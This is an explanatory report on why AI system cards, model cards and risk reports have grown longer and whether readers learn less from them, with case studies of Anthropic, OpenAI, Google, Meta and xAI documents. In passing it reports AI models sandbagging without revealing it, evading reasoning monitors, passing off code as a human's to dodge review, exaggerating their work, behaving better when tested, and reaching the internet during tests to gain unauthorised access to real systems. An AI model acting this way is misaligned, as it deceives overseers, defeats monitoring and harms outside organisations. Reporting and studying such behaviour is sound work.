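# Why AI safety disclosure documents grow longer, and whether they tell readers less

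## What system cards, model cards and safety cases are, and what makes one informative

AI developers publish four kinds of documents about what their models can do, how they were tested, where they fail and why the developer considers them acceptable to release. A model card describes one trained model's intended use, test results and limits. A system card is a longer document, published with a major release, that covers the model, its safeguards and its safety tests. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A risk report is a developer's periodic assessment of how much risk its models pose, with the reasons for that judgment.

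Some of these documents have become very long, such as the 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Critics argue that this length hides what readers need to make decisions. Similar complaints predate the longest cards. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of a study by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, quotes researchers at Berkeley who valued long model cards and system cards but found them "not serving the needs of users or affected people and communities".

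### From the two-page card to the risk report

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each model with a one- to two-page record, called a model card. Researchers had recently shown that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and such faults had been found only after the products were in use. The proposed card has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors (the groups of people and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

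One of the worked examples in that paper is a one-page card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card warns that the program is unsuitable for judging emotion, and its charts show that when the program labels a face as smiling, it is wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Both the warning and the charts are decision-relevant, meaning that they can change what a reader does. For example, a firm that wanted to gauge customers' moods would look for a different program.

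But a finished product usually contains several models along with filters, rankings and rules, and a card for one model leaves most of that out. Meta made this argument when it introduced system cards in 2022, with the ranking of Instagram's feed as an early example (Samadi, 2026, *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*). OpenAI's card for GPT-4 then gave the term its present meaning, a release document in which much of the text covers safety tests and the reasoning behind the release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is typical, and its summary begins with tests for help with chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misaligned behaviour. Developers use these names inconsistently. Google DeepMind uses "model card" for documents with much system-level safety material, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that Sidhpurwala,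 Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, regard as system cards under another name.

Safety cases come from engineering. British nuclear regulation formally introduced them in 1965, and aerospace, car-making and healthcare adopted them later, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A developer writing a safety case starts with a top-level claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and explains why the evidence supports each one. For example, to support the claim that a chatbot gives a novice no meaningful help with building a weapon, the developer would need more than test scores. They would also have to argue that the tests resemble what a determined novice would try, and that the model performed at its full ability during them. A system card can report the same scores and leave that reasoning to the reader.

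In engineering, a safety case covers a system from early design to decommissioning, which is one legitimate reason it can grow long. AI researchers have mostly borrowed a narrower version that covers only the point of deployment. Feakins and colleagues object to this and warn of "paper safety", the engineers' term for a safety case that has become a bureaucratic exercise in approving what someone has already decided.

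The risk report is the newest of the four. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months, whereas a system card appears with each new model. The first edition under that policy was the *Risk Report* (2026) of February. Unlike a system card, it covers all the company's models, including those used only internally, adds security controls and other safeguards, and ends each topic with an overall judgement. It judged the risk of sabotage by AI models to be "very low but not negligible". A safety case has to establish more than that. Anthropic called its pilot report on sabotage a "risk report" to make clear that it was not claiming to have achieved a level of risk fixed in advance.

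### Who reads them, and to decide what

Developers write all four kinds of document about AI systems for readers with very different decisions to make. Ordinary users need to know what they shouldn't rely on a system for. Business buyers decide whether to adopt it and what checks to add. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, describe such a buyer looking in the intended-use section for prohibited uses, using the test results to find where a person should check the output, and using the known weaknesses to decide which extra guardrails to build. Regulators decide whether to investigate or restrict a model. Researchers compare testing methods and choose what to test again. Mitchell and colleagues also had in mind people affected by a model they didn't choose, who might use a model card to seek a remedy.

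The developer's own staff are readers too. Under Anthropic's policy, internal experts draft the risk report and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted text, so they can object if the public version omits something important.

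These readers differ in available time as much as in purpose. The same policy gives formal outside reviewers 30 days. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed only the part of the February report on automated research. It produced two reviews, one of the text as received and one that took account of expected changes. A specialist working like this can use many pages of test detail, but a buyer with an afternoon cannot, and a user with ten minutes will not open the document.

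### Three senses of "informative"

People who disagree about whether a long card is informative may be measuring different things. One measure is total information, the number of findings in the document relevant to a decision. Another is information per page, that number divided by the page count. A third is how many of those findings a reader with limited time comes across, which depends on how much they read and where the findings are.

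An invented example shows how the three differ. Suppose a 100-page card holds 10 decision-relevant findings, each on its own page, and its 200-page successor holds 12. Someone reads 30 randomly chosen pages of each.

| | 100-page card | 200-page card |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 10 | 12 |
| Findings per page | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Findings met, on average, in 30 random pages | 30/100 × 10 = 3 | 30/200 × 12 = 1.8 |

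The longer card contains more findings, but this reader comes away with fewer, and would have to read 50 pages of it to meet three on average. Someone who reads every page finds two more in the new card than in the old one, but has to read a hundred more pages. Someone who reads the same share of each card also loses nothing, since 30 per cent of the old card yields 3 findings on average and 30 per cent of the new one yields 3.6. The complaint about length therefore applies to people whose reading time is fixed, which probably means most readers outside the developer and its reviewers.

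People use the contents page, search for a word, or read the summary and stop, rather than reading pages at random. If the developer put all 12 findings into a two-page summary, a reader who began there would see them all without needing the other 198 pages. If the findings were in the appendices, someone reading from the front might see none. Arrangement can therefore matter more than length. But the developer also chooses what goes into the summary, so a reader who relies on it could miss an awkward finding on page 160.

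Developers can also disclose less information in total, which a page count would not show. Meta's card for its LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, with 67 per cent from a collection of web pages called CCNet and 4.5 per cent from the code-sharing site GitHub. For LLaMA 2, as NTIA points out, Meta said only that it used a "new mix of data from publicly available sources".

### Measuring the text

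Counting decision-relevant findings takes judgement, and no one can do it by hand for thousands of documents, so researchers who study company reports count features of the wording instead. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017), a study of the annual reports that American companies file with their regulator, defines four such features exactly. The examples below are invented.

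| Measure | Meaning | How Dyer and colleagues count it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Wording so general that it would fit many other documents of the same kind | Share of words in sentences containing a four-word phrase that at least 75 per cent of firms use that year | "We take safety seriously and continue to invest in it." |
| Stickiness | Share of a document carried over unchanged from its previous edition | Share of words in sentences containing an eight-word phrase from the same firm's previous report | "We trained the model on public, licensed and synthetic data", in the spring card and again in the autumn one |
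| Redundancy | Text repeated within one document | Share of words in sentences that recur word for word elsewhere in the document | "The filter stopped most harmful requests", in the summary and in two later chapters |
| Specificity | How often a text names particular things, dates, places or quantities | Named people, places, organisations, dates, times, percentages and sums of money per 1,000 words | "On 4 March, testers at Northfield Labs in Leeds beat the filter in 3.5 per cent of attempts." |

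Researchers choose their own cut-offs for boilerplate, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare. In *Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality*, a study of Japanese company reports, Aikawa and Yoshida (2026) count an eight-word phrase as boilerplate if it appears in 30 per cent of reports.

A more serious difficulty is that none of these features is the same as usefulness, as Dyer and colleagues acknowledge. A sentence can be full of names and dates and still not matter to any reader. Standard wording may even help, because readers who know it will notice when one company departs from it. Repetition can help too. In the invented 200-page card, someone who reads 30 random pages has a 15 per cent chance of seeing a finding that appears on one page, and about a 28 per cent chance if it appears on two. High redundancy is a bad sign mainly when the repeated sentences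 are not useful in the first place.

### Suspected causes, proposed remedies and the claim itself

Critics blame the growth on three things:

- Fear of lawsuits encourages litigation-proofing, in which authors add text so that a court cannot fault the document for an omission.
- Checklists reward mention over substance, because a completeness score (a grade for how many expected items a document mentions) rises with every item an author adds, however deep in the text it lies.
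- Carried-over text accumulates, because cutting an old paragraph takes a decision and keeping it takes none.

The remedies on offer are also three:

- Page limits force authors to choose what to leave out.
- Structured fields, fixed slots that must hold a stated kind of answer in the same place in every document, let readers find and compare answers quickly; NTIA's model is the nutrition label on food.
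- Outside review, examination by people who do not answer to the author and are expected to look for faults, can catch what is false or missing.

Mitchell and colleagues recommended third-party audits alongside even their two-page model card, because they thought the card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever fills it in.

The case against long disclosure documents is that documents of the same kind are getting longer and that readers get less decision-relevant information from them than they used to. Either claim can be true without the other. The commentator thezvi, for example, complained in *Anthropic Risk Report* about having another 186 pages to read when the August 2026 edition came out, but judged almost all of it meaningfully new.

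A larger study, from Japan, suggests that documents can grow longer without telling readers less. In 2019 Japan's financial regulator told listed companies to describe their risks specifically, in plain language and in connection with their strategy. Aikawa and Yoshida compared the risk sections of 1,977 companies in the four fiscal years before that reform year and the five after it. The typical section grew by roughly 60 per cent, while boilerplate stayed at about a third of the text. Similarity to the previous year's section, on a scale where 1 means identical, fell from 0.957 to 0.922, so companies were rewriting more than before. Specificity, measured as the number of particulars relative to the number of words, fell by about a tenth. Because the sections are so much longer, the typical one probably names more particulars than it did before the reform, but readers have to go through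 more words to reach each one.

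## How long frontier system cards have become, laboratory by laboratory

The system card for Claude 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, had at least 103 pages. Thirteen months later, the card for Claude Fable 5 had 319. Other developers' documents have not grown in the same way. OpenAI often publishes a short update to an older card, Google splits its results between two kinds of document, and some models have come out before their card or without one.

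### Page counts and word counts

Most of the counts below come from people who read or stored the files. The figure for Claude 4 is a minimum because it comes from a page reference. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of how developers report on dangerous abilities, places the card's biology and chemistry tests on pages 88 to 103. AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* gives 232 pages for that model, and Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a note on an archived copy of the Fable 5 card, gives 319 pages. The only figure for Fable 5.1 is the phrase "200+ page model card" in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a post on thezvi's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. The word count for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, comes from Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index.

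| Date | Developer | Document | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 4 system card | At least 103 pages |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 update | 26 pages |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 system card | 232 pages |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card | 319 pages |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card | More than 200 pages |
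| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra system card | About 28,000 words |

Anthropic's cards clearly grew between May 2025 and June 2026. It is harder to tell whether they have kept growing, because the figure "200+" is too imprecise to show whether the Fable 5.1 card is shorter than the one before it.

Pages are also a poor unit for comparing developers, because one page may hold a single chart and the next a dense table, and because OpenAI also publishes its cards as web pages, which have no page numbers. Character counts work better. A web transcription of Anthropic's Fable 5 card has about 517,000 characters, while the web version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 248,000, including appendices that OpenAI added after release. At six and a half characters per word, counting the space, the Fable 5 card has roughly 80,000 words, about the length of a novel.

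The widest count is in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), written for the newsletter Free Systems. It covers 22 model and system cards, along with their release pages and evaluation reports. Together these run to about 476,000 words, or about 33 hours of reading at 240 words a minute. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or a little over two hours each.

These two figures can't describe the same set of documents. Twenty-two cards averaging 30,700 words would come to about 675,000 words, well above the total. The average must therefore cover at most 15 documents, presumably those that Campsie and colleagues classed as system cards, without the shorter model cards. Anthropic's reports, which are the longest on average, also raise the figure considerably. OpenAI's longest card in the collection, for Astra, is below the average at 28,000 words. A typical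 card from a developer other than Anthropic is probably much shorter than 30,700 words.

### Updates, addenda and web pages

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the release document for GPT-5.2, is short partly because the model belongs to the same series as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI reported new test results and referred readers to the older cards for much of the rest.

| Question a reader may have | Answer in the GPT-5.2 update | Where to find the rest |
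|---|---|---|
| How does OpenAI keep the model safe in general? | The approach is "largely the same" as before | The GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards |
| What stops people from using it to make biological weapons? | OpenAI has applied the safeguards that go with a "High" capability rating | The GPT-5 card |
| How would OpenAI protect a model with High ability in hacking? | A short passage on training, monitoring and enforcement | A separate article on OpenAI's website |
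| How did older models score when they came out? | Scores for the latest versions of those models, which may differ | The older models' own cards |

The second row matters most for a regulator. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.2 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it judged the models to be "on the cusp" of that ability. The case for releasing them therefore depends heavily on the safeguards, and a reader of the update has to open another document to find out what they are. Because of the word "largely" in the first row, someone who reads all three documents still has to work out which parts of the old approach no longer apply.

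The 26 pages contain findings that could change a decision. In one test, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts and measured how often the model answered anyway. When the instructions required a strict format, such as a single whole number, GPT-5.2 Thinking (the version that reasons before answering) failed 88.8 per cent of the time, against 34.3 per cent for its predecessor. A firm that wants a model to copy figures from scanned invoices into a fixed form would need to know this. But on a sample of real conversations, the rate of deceptive answers fell from 7.7 to 1.6 per cent.

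Even in a short document, a reader who skims can miss a bad result. OpenAI summed up its tests of disallowed content by writing that both GPT-5.2 models "generally perform on par with or better than" their predecessors. But in the table above that sentence, GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version, scored lower than its predecessor in 5 of 11 categories. Its score on hate, for example, fell from 0.897 to 0.802, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI warns that the scores vary somewhat from run to run.

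The December PDF is also now incomplete. On 24 April 2026 OpenAI added a section to the web version on whether another model could detect misbehaviour by reading GPT-5.2 Thinking's written reasoning. Detection had become somewhat harder than with GPT-5 Thinking, and the regression included what appeared to be genuine cases of the model deliberately underperforming without revealing this in its reasoning. OpenAI's announcement on its main website, *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, has only two short paragraphs and a link.

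Later releases follow the same pattern. For the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, a full card on 9 July and an update in August. Four of the eight latest documents on *Deployment safety*, the web page where OpenAI collects its cards, are addenda or updates. A reader looking for information on GPT-6.1 Terra, for instance, has to find an addendum to the Astra card. In the month after the Astra card's release, OpenAI corrected some of the card's health scores, rewrote parts of the alignment section, and added appendices on two smaller models and on a line of always-on agents.

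OpenAI doesn't reprint its description of safeguards in every update, which keeps the updates shorter and makes it easier for regular readers to find what has changed. But newcomers have to put the full account together from several places, so the length of any single OpenAI document understates how much they have to read.

### Short, late and missing cards

Google was slow to publish a model card in 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had promised to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. On 2 April 2025, a spokesperson said model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's latest model, were "forthcoming", but a week later Google had still not published one (Fortune, 2025). When the card appeared, an AI governance expert called it "meager" in Fortune.

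Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) includes, according to the company, more essential information than earlier cards, on subjects such as training data and intended uses. Google publishes its full safety results in separate reports and summarises them in the model cards. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* explains how the company identified which people the model might help to cause severe harm, and how it might help them. Comparing only a Google model card with an Anthropic system card therefore understates how much Google discloses. Some cards also rely on earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on known limitations and acceptable use.

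Meta's card for Llama 4, released the same spring, was about as long and detailed as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune, and AI safety experts criticised it too. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta published no technical report for the model. Meta did produce a dedicated safety and preparedness report for a later model, Muse Spark. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

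xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) noted on 17 July 2025 in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, from August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation. That depends on what counts as extensive, since xAI had already published several cards, including the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), which covers malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities. The cards' purpose has also changed. In the *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, xAI says the main aim is to set out what the model can and cannot do, so that readers know where it is useful.

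An average length, such as the one from Free Systems, excludes models released without a card. A missing card is a bigger problem for readers than an overlong one, because a reader with enough time can still search 319 pages, but a buyer considering Grok 4 in July 2025 had no card to consult.

### What readers get for the extra pages

The longer cards report more about dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared developers and rated Anthropic's reporting on biology and chemistry as highly detailed. It included more than ten evaluations and gave scores for humans and other AI systems alongside the model's. A score of 60 per cent, say, means little until a reader knows how well an expert does. The institute rated Google's reporting for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed, and found no such evaluations for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A year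 later, thezvi wrote in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's card was "a light read" and lacked many things found in Anthropic's cards.

Longer documents are not more detailed on every subject. In the GPT-5.2 update, OpenAI named three sources of training data: public information on the internet, material from partner companies, and material from users, trainers and researchers. The Astra card, published nine months later, is longer, but in it OpenAI wrote only that it had trained the model on "diverse datasets" and filtered them. The next paragraph, about how OpenAI trains its models to reason, has the same five sentences in both documents, word for word. This comparison covers only one short passage.

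OpenAI opens the Astra card with the seven points it considers most important about the launch's safety, so a reader with ten minutes would see them. One unfavourable point is that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors in adversarial tests.

Comparing two developers' models is harder, and longer cards do not help much. Campsie and colleagues point out that developers often run different tests and, even when they report the same one, may use different versions, tools or settings. A buyer who reads two long cards may find very few comparable results.

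A reader may also want to know how the developer got from its tests to its decision to release. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which compares eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, proposes that an outsider should be able to trace each step from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. If a step is missing, even a candid, detailed document may leave the reader with little more than the company's own verdict, and adding test results does not fill the gap.

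### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023, is the best-known attempt to score AI companies on disclosure over several years. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots. The index has 100 indicators, and a company gets a point for each one it satisfies. Every indicator has a definition, notes on how much disclosure earns the point and a sample answer. One group of indicators covers the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, another covers the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and the last covers how people use it and with what effects. The researchers gather each company's disclosures, score them and let the company respond.

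*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025 (40.69 unrounded). The 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable, but the fall appears to support the critics, since it suggests that AI companies disclosed less over a period in which some of their safety documents were very long.

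Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators on new subjects and made several others harder to satisfy, so a company could have published the same information in both years and lost points.

The companies also changed. Only nine of the 13 in the 2025 edition were in the 2024 edition. The four newcomers scored low: DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49 instead of 40.69, so they account for about half of the fall. The remaining nine points also reflect the new indicators and the departure of five companies that were in the 2024 average.

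Companies also cooperated less. In 2024 all nine returning companies prepared their own reports for the index, which could include previously unpublished information. In 2025 only seven did, and the researchers compiled the reports for the other two, Anthropic and Mistral. A company that stops preparing its own report can therefore lose points even if it removes nothing from its published documents.

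But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still among the top scorers. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 in the year it released Llama 4 without a technical report, and Mistral dropped from 55 to 18. Seven of the nine returning companies lost points, while Writer gained and IBM rose to 95, the highest score in any edition.

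The index covers all of a company's disclosure, and system cards are only one part of that. A developer could add a hundred pages of safety tests and gain few points, while a short table naming its main data sources might gain several. This may be why Anthropic, whose cards are the longest, is in a middle group of companies that averages 36, far behind IBM. Anthropic does disclose more than OpenAI. It satisfied every indicator that OpenAI did except two, which cover rewards for reporting flaws and how long the company keeps data.

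Wan and colleagues conclude that companies publish many evaluations of their leading models, but often describe their methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on those questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Until readers know the overlap, they learn less from each extra page of results in a system card than they appear to.

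Anthropic's system cards therefore clearly grew longer between May 2025 and June 2026, but the pattern is patchy among other developers. The claim that readers learn less best fits people with limited time. At 240 words a minute, someone with two hours could finish the 28,000-word Astra card but only about a third of the Fable 5 card. A specialist who reads everything probably learns more from Anthropic's long cards, but even those cards contain too little information about training data and how to reproduce the tests, and a page limit would not add it.

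## What fills the 319 pages of the Claude Fable 5 system card

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards on subjects such as biology and hacking. Mythos 5 doesn't have those safeguards, and at first only a small group of trusted partners could use it. One system card covers both, and the page counts below come from its table of contents.

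| Part | Pages | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cover, changelog, summary and contents | 11 | What did Anthropic find, and where are the details? |
| Introduction | 3 | How did Anthropic train the model, and which safeguards are new? |
| Catastrophic risks | 42 | Could the model help people build biological or chemical weapons, automate AI research, or cause a disaster by acting against its developer's wishes? |
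| Hacking | 12 | How well can it attack computer systems, and how hard are the safeguards to break? |
| Harmful requests | 18 | How does it respond on subjects such as self-harm, child safety and elections? |
| Work as an agent | 11 | Will it carry out malicious tasks, and can hidden instructions hijack it? |
| Alignment | 119 | Does it behave as Anthropic intends? |
| Model welfare | 34 | Does it seem content with its own circumstances? |
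| Capabilities | 56 | How well does it write code, do research and handle office work? |
| Appendix | 13 | What did it answer in the welfare interviews, and what did Anthropic block during one benchmark? |

The parts on catastrophic risks and hacking, which bear most directly on the release, together take up 54 pages, or 17 per cent of the card. Alignment takes up 37 per cent.

Anthropic uses 36 of the 119 alignment pages to examine whether its alignment tests are reliable. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and Mythos 5 showed more signs of this than earlier models. A developer then needs further tests to show that the first results are meaningful. Defenders of long cards say that new tests address new risks, and that explains these pages well.

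### From test results to safeguards

The biology chapter has the clearest example of a result that led to a safeguard. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the upper one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed the lower threshold but not the upper one, though it found the second judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

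The strongest evidence that the model might be near the upper threshold is on pages 22 and 23. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the other three pairs produced plans that beat all three specialist pairs' plans on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

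Anthropic gave Fable 5 new classifiers, which are programs that detect requests on certain subjects. When one triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app notifies the user.

The two-page summary covers the verdict on biology but omits a serious reservation on page 18. Anthropic thought that a highly sophisticated state attacker that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model. It did not think that such attackers were making this a priority. A regulator deciding whether to demand better security would want to know about this risk.

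The chapter on hacking is similar. Mythos 5 had the strongest hacking abilities of any model Anthropic had evaluated, so the case for a general release depends on how well the safeguards hold. The tests of those safeguards take up four pages, 65 to 68, and Anthropic concluded that the safeguards are extremely difficult but not impossible to break. Anthropic gives the specific reasoning behind its classifiers on hacking, biology and chemistry in the launch post, not in the card.

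Some conclusions are hard to check even though the system card has 42 pages on catastrophic risks. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was not close to automating AI research, mainly because its own staff had used the model extensively and did not find it close to replacing them. Anthropic describes five of the model's failures as evidence. In one, Claude tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. But outsiders cannot repeat the staff's experience. METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Its result was consistent with Anthropic's, but it wanted more time, tests and information from the company to make a confident assessment.

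The blogger nostalgebraist made a related complaint about the Claude 4 card of May 2025, which had roughly 120 pages, saying that its conclusions were under-supported. This complaint can conflict with the one about length, since better support may take more pages. The Fable 5 card also has pages that support no conclusion, including about three of results from a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic once used these tasks to rule out dangerous ability, reasoning that a model that failed them could not speed up research much. Recent models pass all but one of the tasks, so Anthropic no longer relies on them and printed the scores only for comparison.

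Most of the remaining chapters are for different readers. A business buyer can use the 56 pages on capabilities and the 11 on agents. The welfare chapter is for people who think an AI model may have interests of its own, and it has little bearing on whether the model endangers the public.

### What Anthropic changed after publication

The changelog on page 2 lists two rounds of edits. Most of the 11 June edits are minor, such as a switch to American spelling and a corrected model name on some figures. One group of entries concerns a change in how the product behaves.

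In the first version, Anthropic announced safeguards that would make Claude less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, the most advanced kind. Unlike the safeguards for biology and hacking, these would "not be visible to the user", so a customer building such a model could have received deliberately weaker help without knowing it. Two days later, Anthropic switched to the method it uses for the other subjects, in which an Opus model takes over and app users see a notice.

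In the changelog entry, Anthropic says that the safeguards' behaviour has changed and that an Opus model now takes over, but not that it had planned to hide the earlier safeguards from users. Readers can learn of that plan only from the old text or from a passage about the initial version that Anthropic kept at the end of the welfare chapter, on page 250.

This episode also supports the defenders of long cards. A reader on Hacker News quoted the passage 52 minutes after someone posted the card there. A document can be too long for most individuals and still get a quick and thorough reading when many people open it at once. David Rein argued in July 2026 that hundreds of pages are better than silence, and in this case he was right, because customers might never have learned of the hidden safeguard if Anthropic had left it out of the card. But Anthropic could also have put the sentence in the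 summary, so silence was not the only alternative to a long card.

In the second round of edits, on 25 June, Anthropic corrected a risk rating. It had called the risk from misalignment "low" in the summary but "very low" in the body, and it changed the summary to "very low".

Some corrections to older cards are harder to find. On pages 48 to 50, Anthropic explains that a bug had affected a test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. It reran the test on ten models, and the speedup for Opus 4.7, for example, rose from about 35 times to about 51 times. Anthropic also notes there that the Sonnet 4.6 card wrongly gives 16.53 where the original analysis gave 22.33. Someone who reads only the Sonnet 4.6 card may not learn of the error.

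### How much text carries over to the next card

The card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is shorter than the Fable 5 card. The last item in Anthropic's contents list starts on page 210, and the same item took up four pages in the earlier card, so the new one probably has about 213 pages, a third fewer. Most of the reduction comes from the alignment part, which went from 119 pages to 49.

Stickiness, or how much text is carried over, varies greatly within a card. The table below compares each passage with the matching one in the earlier card, using the eight-word rule from Dyer and colleagues.

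| Passage | Earlier card | Words | Carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and process, Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | 195 | 89% |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk findings, Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | 195 | 11% |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk findings, Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | 196 | 11% |

These three passages are short, and the figure for a whole card could be quite different. But they suggest what a returning reader can skip. In the passage on training, the only substantive new sentence gives the date the model's knowledge ends. In the two summaries of risk findings, only the opening sentence, about testing the model's overall level of risk in several areas, counts as carried over.

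One sentence in the training passage, "Output quality varies by language", appears in both Fable cards. It is boilerplate because it would fit almost any language model, and it does not help a buyer in Jakarta judge the model's Indonesian. The rule above misses it because the sentence has only five words.

Other repetition is useful. Anthropic defines the lower weapons threshold in the same words in both cards, so readers can be sure that it did not move the threshold between June and September. The sentence after the definition also recurs: "It is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold." But readers learn less about a particular model from that sentence each time it reappears.

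Anthropic made good and bad cuts in the shorter Fable 5.1 card. It stopped running the AI research tasks that no longer affected its decision, which is a clear improvement. But it also replaced the Fable 5 card's five worked examples of specific failures with a general account of how the model falls short of human researchers. For instance, the model often presents guesses as facts and exaggerates how complete its work is. The examples would be more useful to a research manager deciding how closely to supervise the model.

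### A changed risk rating

In the June card, Anthropic rated the risk of significant harm from misaligned actions by its models as very low, though higher than before Mythos Preview, a model from April. Anthropic still described Fable 5's alignment risk as very low in the Opus 5 card on 24 July. On page 2 of the Fable 5.1 card, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low".

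Anthropic had made this change in its August Risk Report because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

Anthropic put the change in the summary, but it is still easy to miss, much as investors miss changes in company reports. The change is one word near the end of a long paragraph that also covers weapons and AI research. In the overview of findings on page 16, Anthropic didn't give the rating and wrote only that the new model's abilities do not raise the risk above the August assessment. The explanation is on pages 43 and 44 and ends by stating that the risk "remains low".

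Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote in the summary of the Opus 5.5 card that its overall assessment "remains" that the risk is low, without mentioning the earlier rating. The summary of the Fable 5 card also uses the word "remains", but with a different rating.

Older copies make the comparison harder still. In the 11 June text, which is still online, Anthropic (2026) gives the rating in the summary as "low". A reader who compares that summary with the one for Opus 5.5 will see no change. The launch post adds to the confusion because Anthropic used "low" there for something else, the amount of misaligned behaviour in its automated tests.

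On page 43, Anthropic explains that it chose the new rating, "low", because of the incidents, though it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating for the models in the August report. The new rating therefore does not mean that Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 in alignment tests. A customer might reasonably carry on as before, but a regulator might want to ask how the models got out of the tests.

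Anthropic's changelog covers only edits to a single card. A short list of changes from one card to the next would help returning readers more. The list here compares the two Fable cards.

| Subject | Fable 5, June | Fable 5.1, September |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from misalignment | Very low | Low, because of incidents in cybersecurity tests |
| Ability to act without monitors noticing | No stronger than in earlier models | Somewhat stronger than in earlier models |
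| Crop-protection exercise | Two of three non-specialist teams beat every specialist team | Specialist teams did slightly better overall |
| State attacker getting at unprotected biological abilities | A significant chance, given a determined attempt | Not mentioned in the overview of findings |
| Failures at research work | Five detailed examples | General description only |

The second row may matter as much as the first. One test measured whether a model could do something covert without a monitor noticing. Without extended reasoning, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts, compared with 15 per cent for Mythos Preview, which faced an older monitor. Anthropic did not think this meant the new model was significantly better at undermining its oversight.

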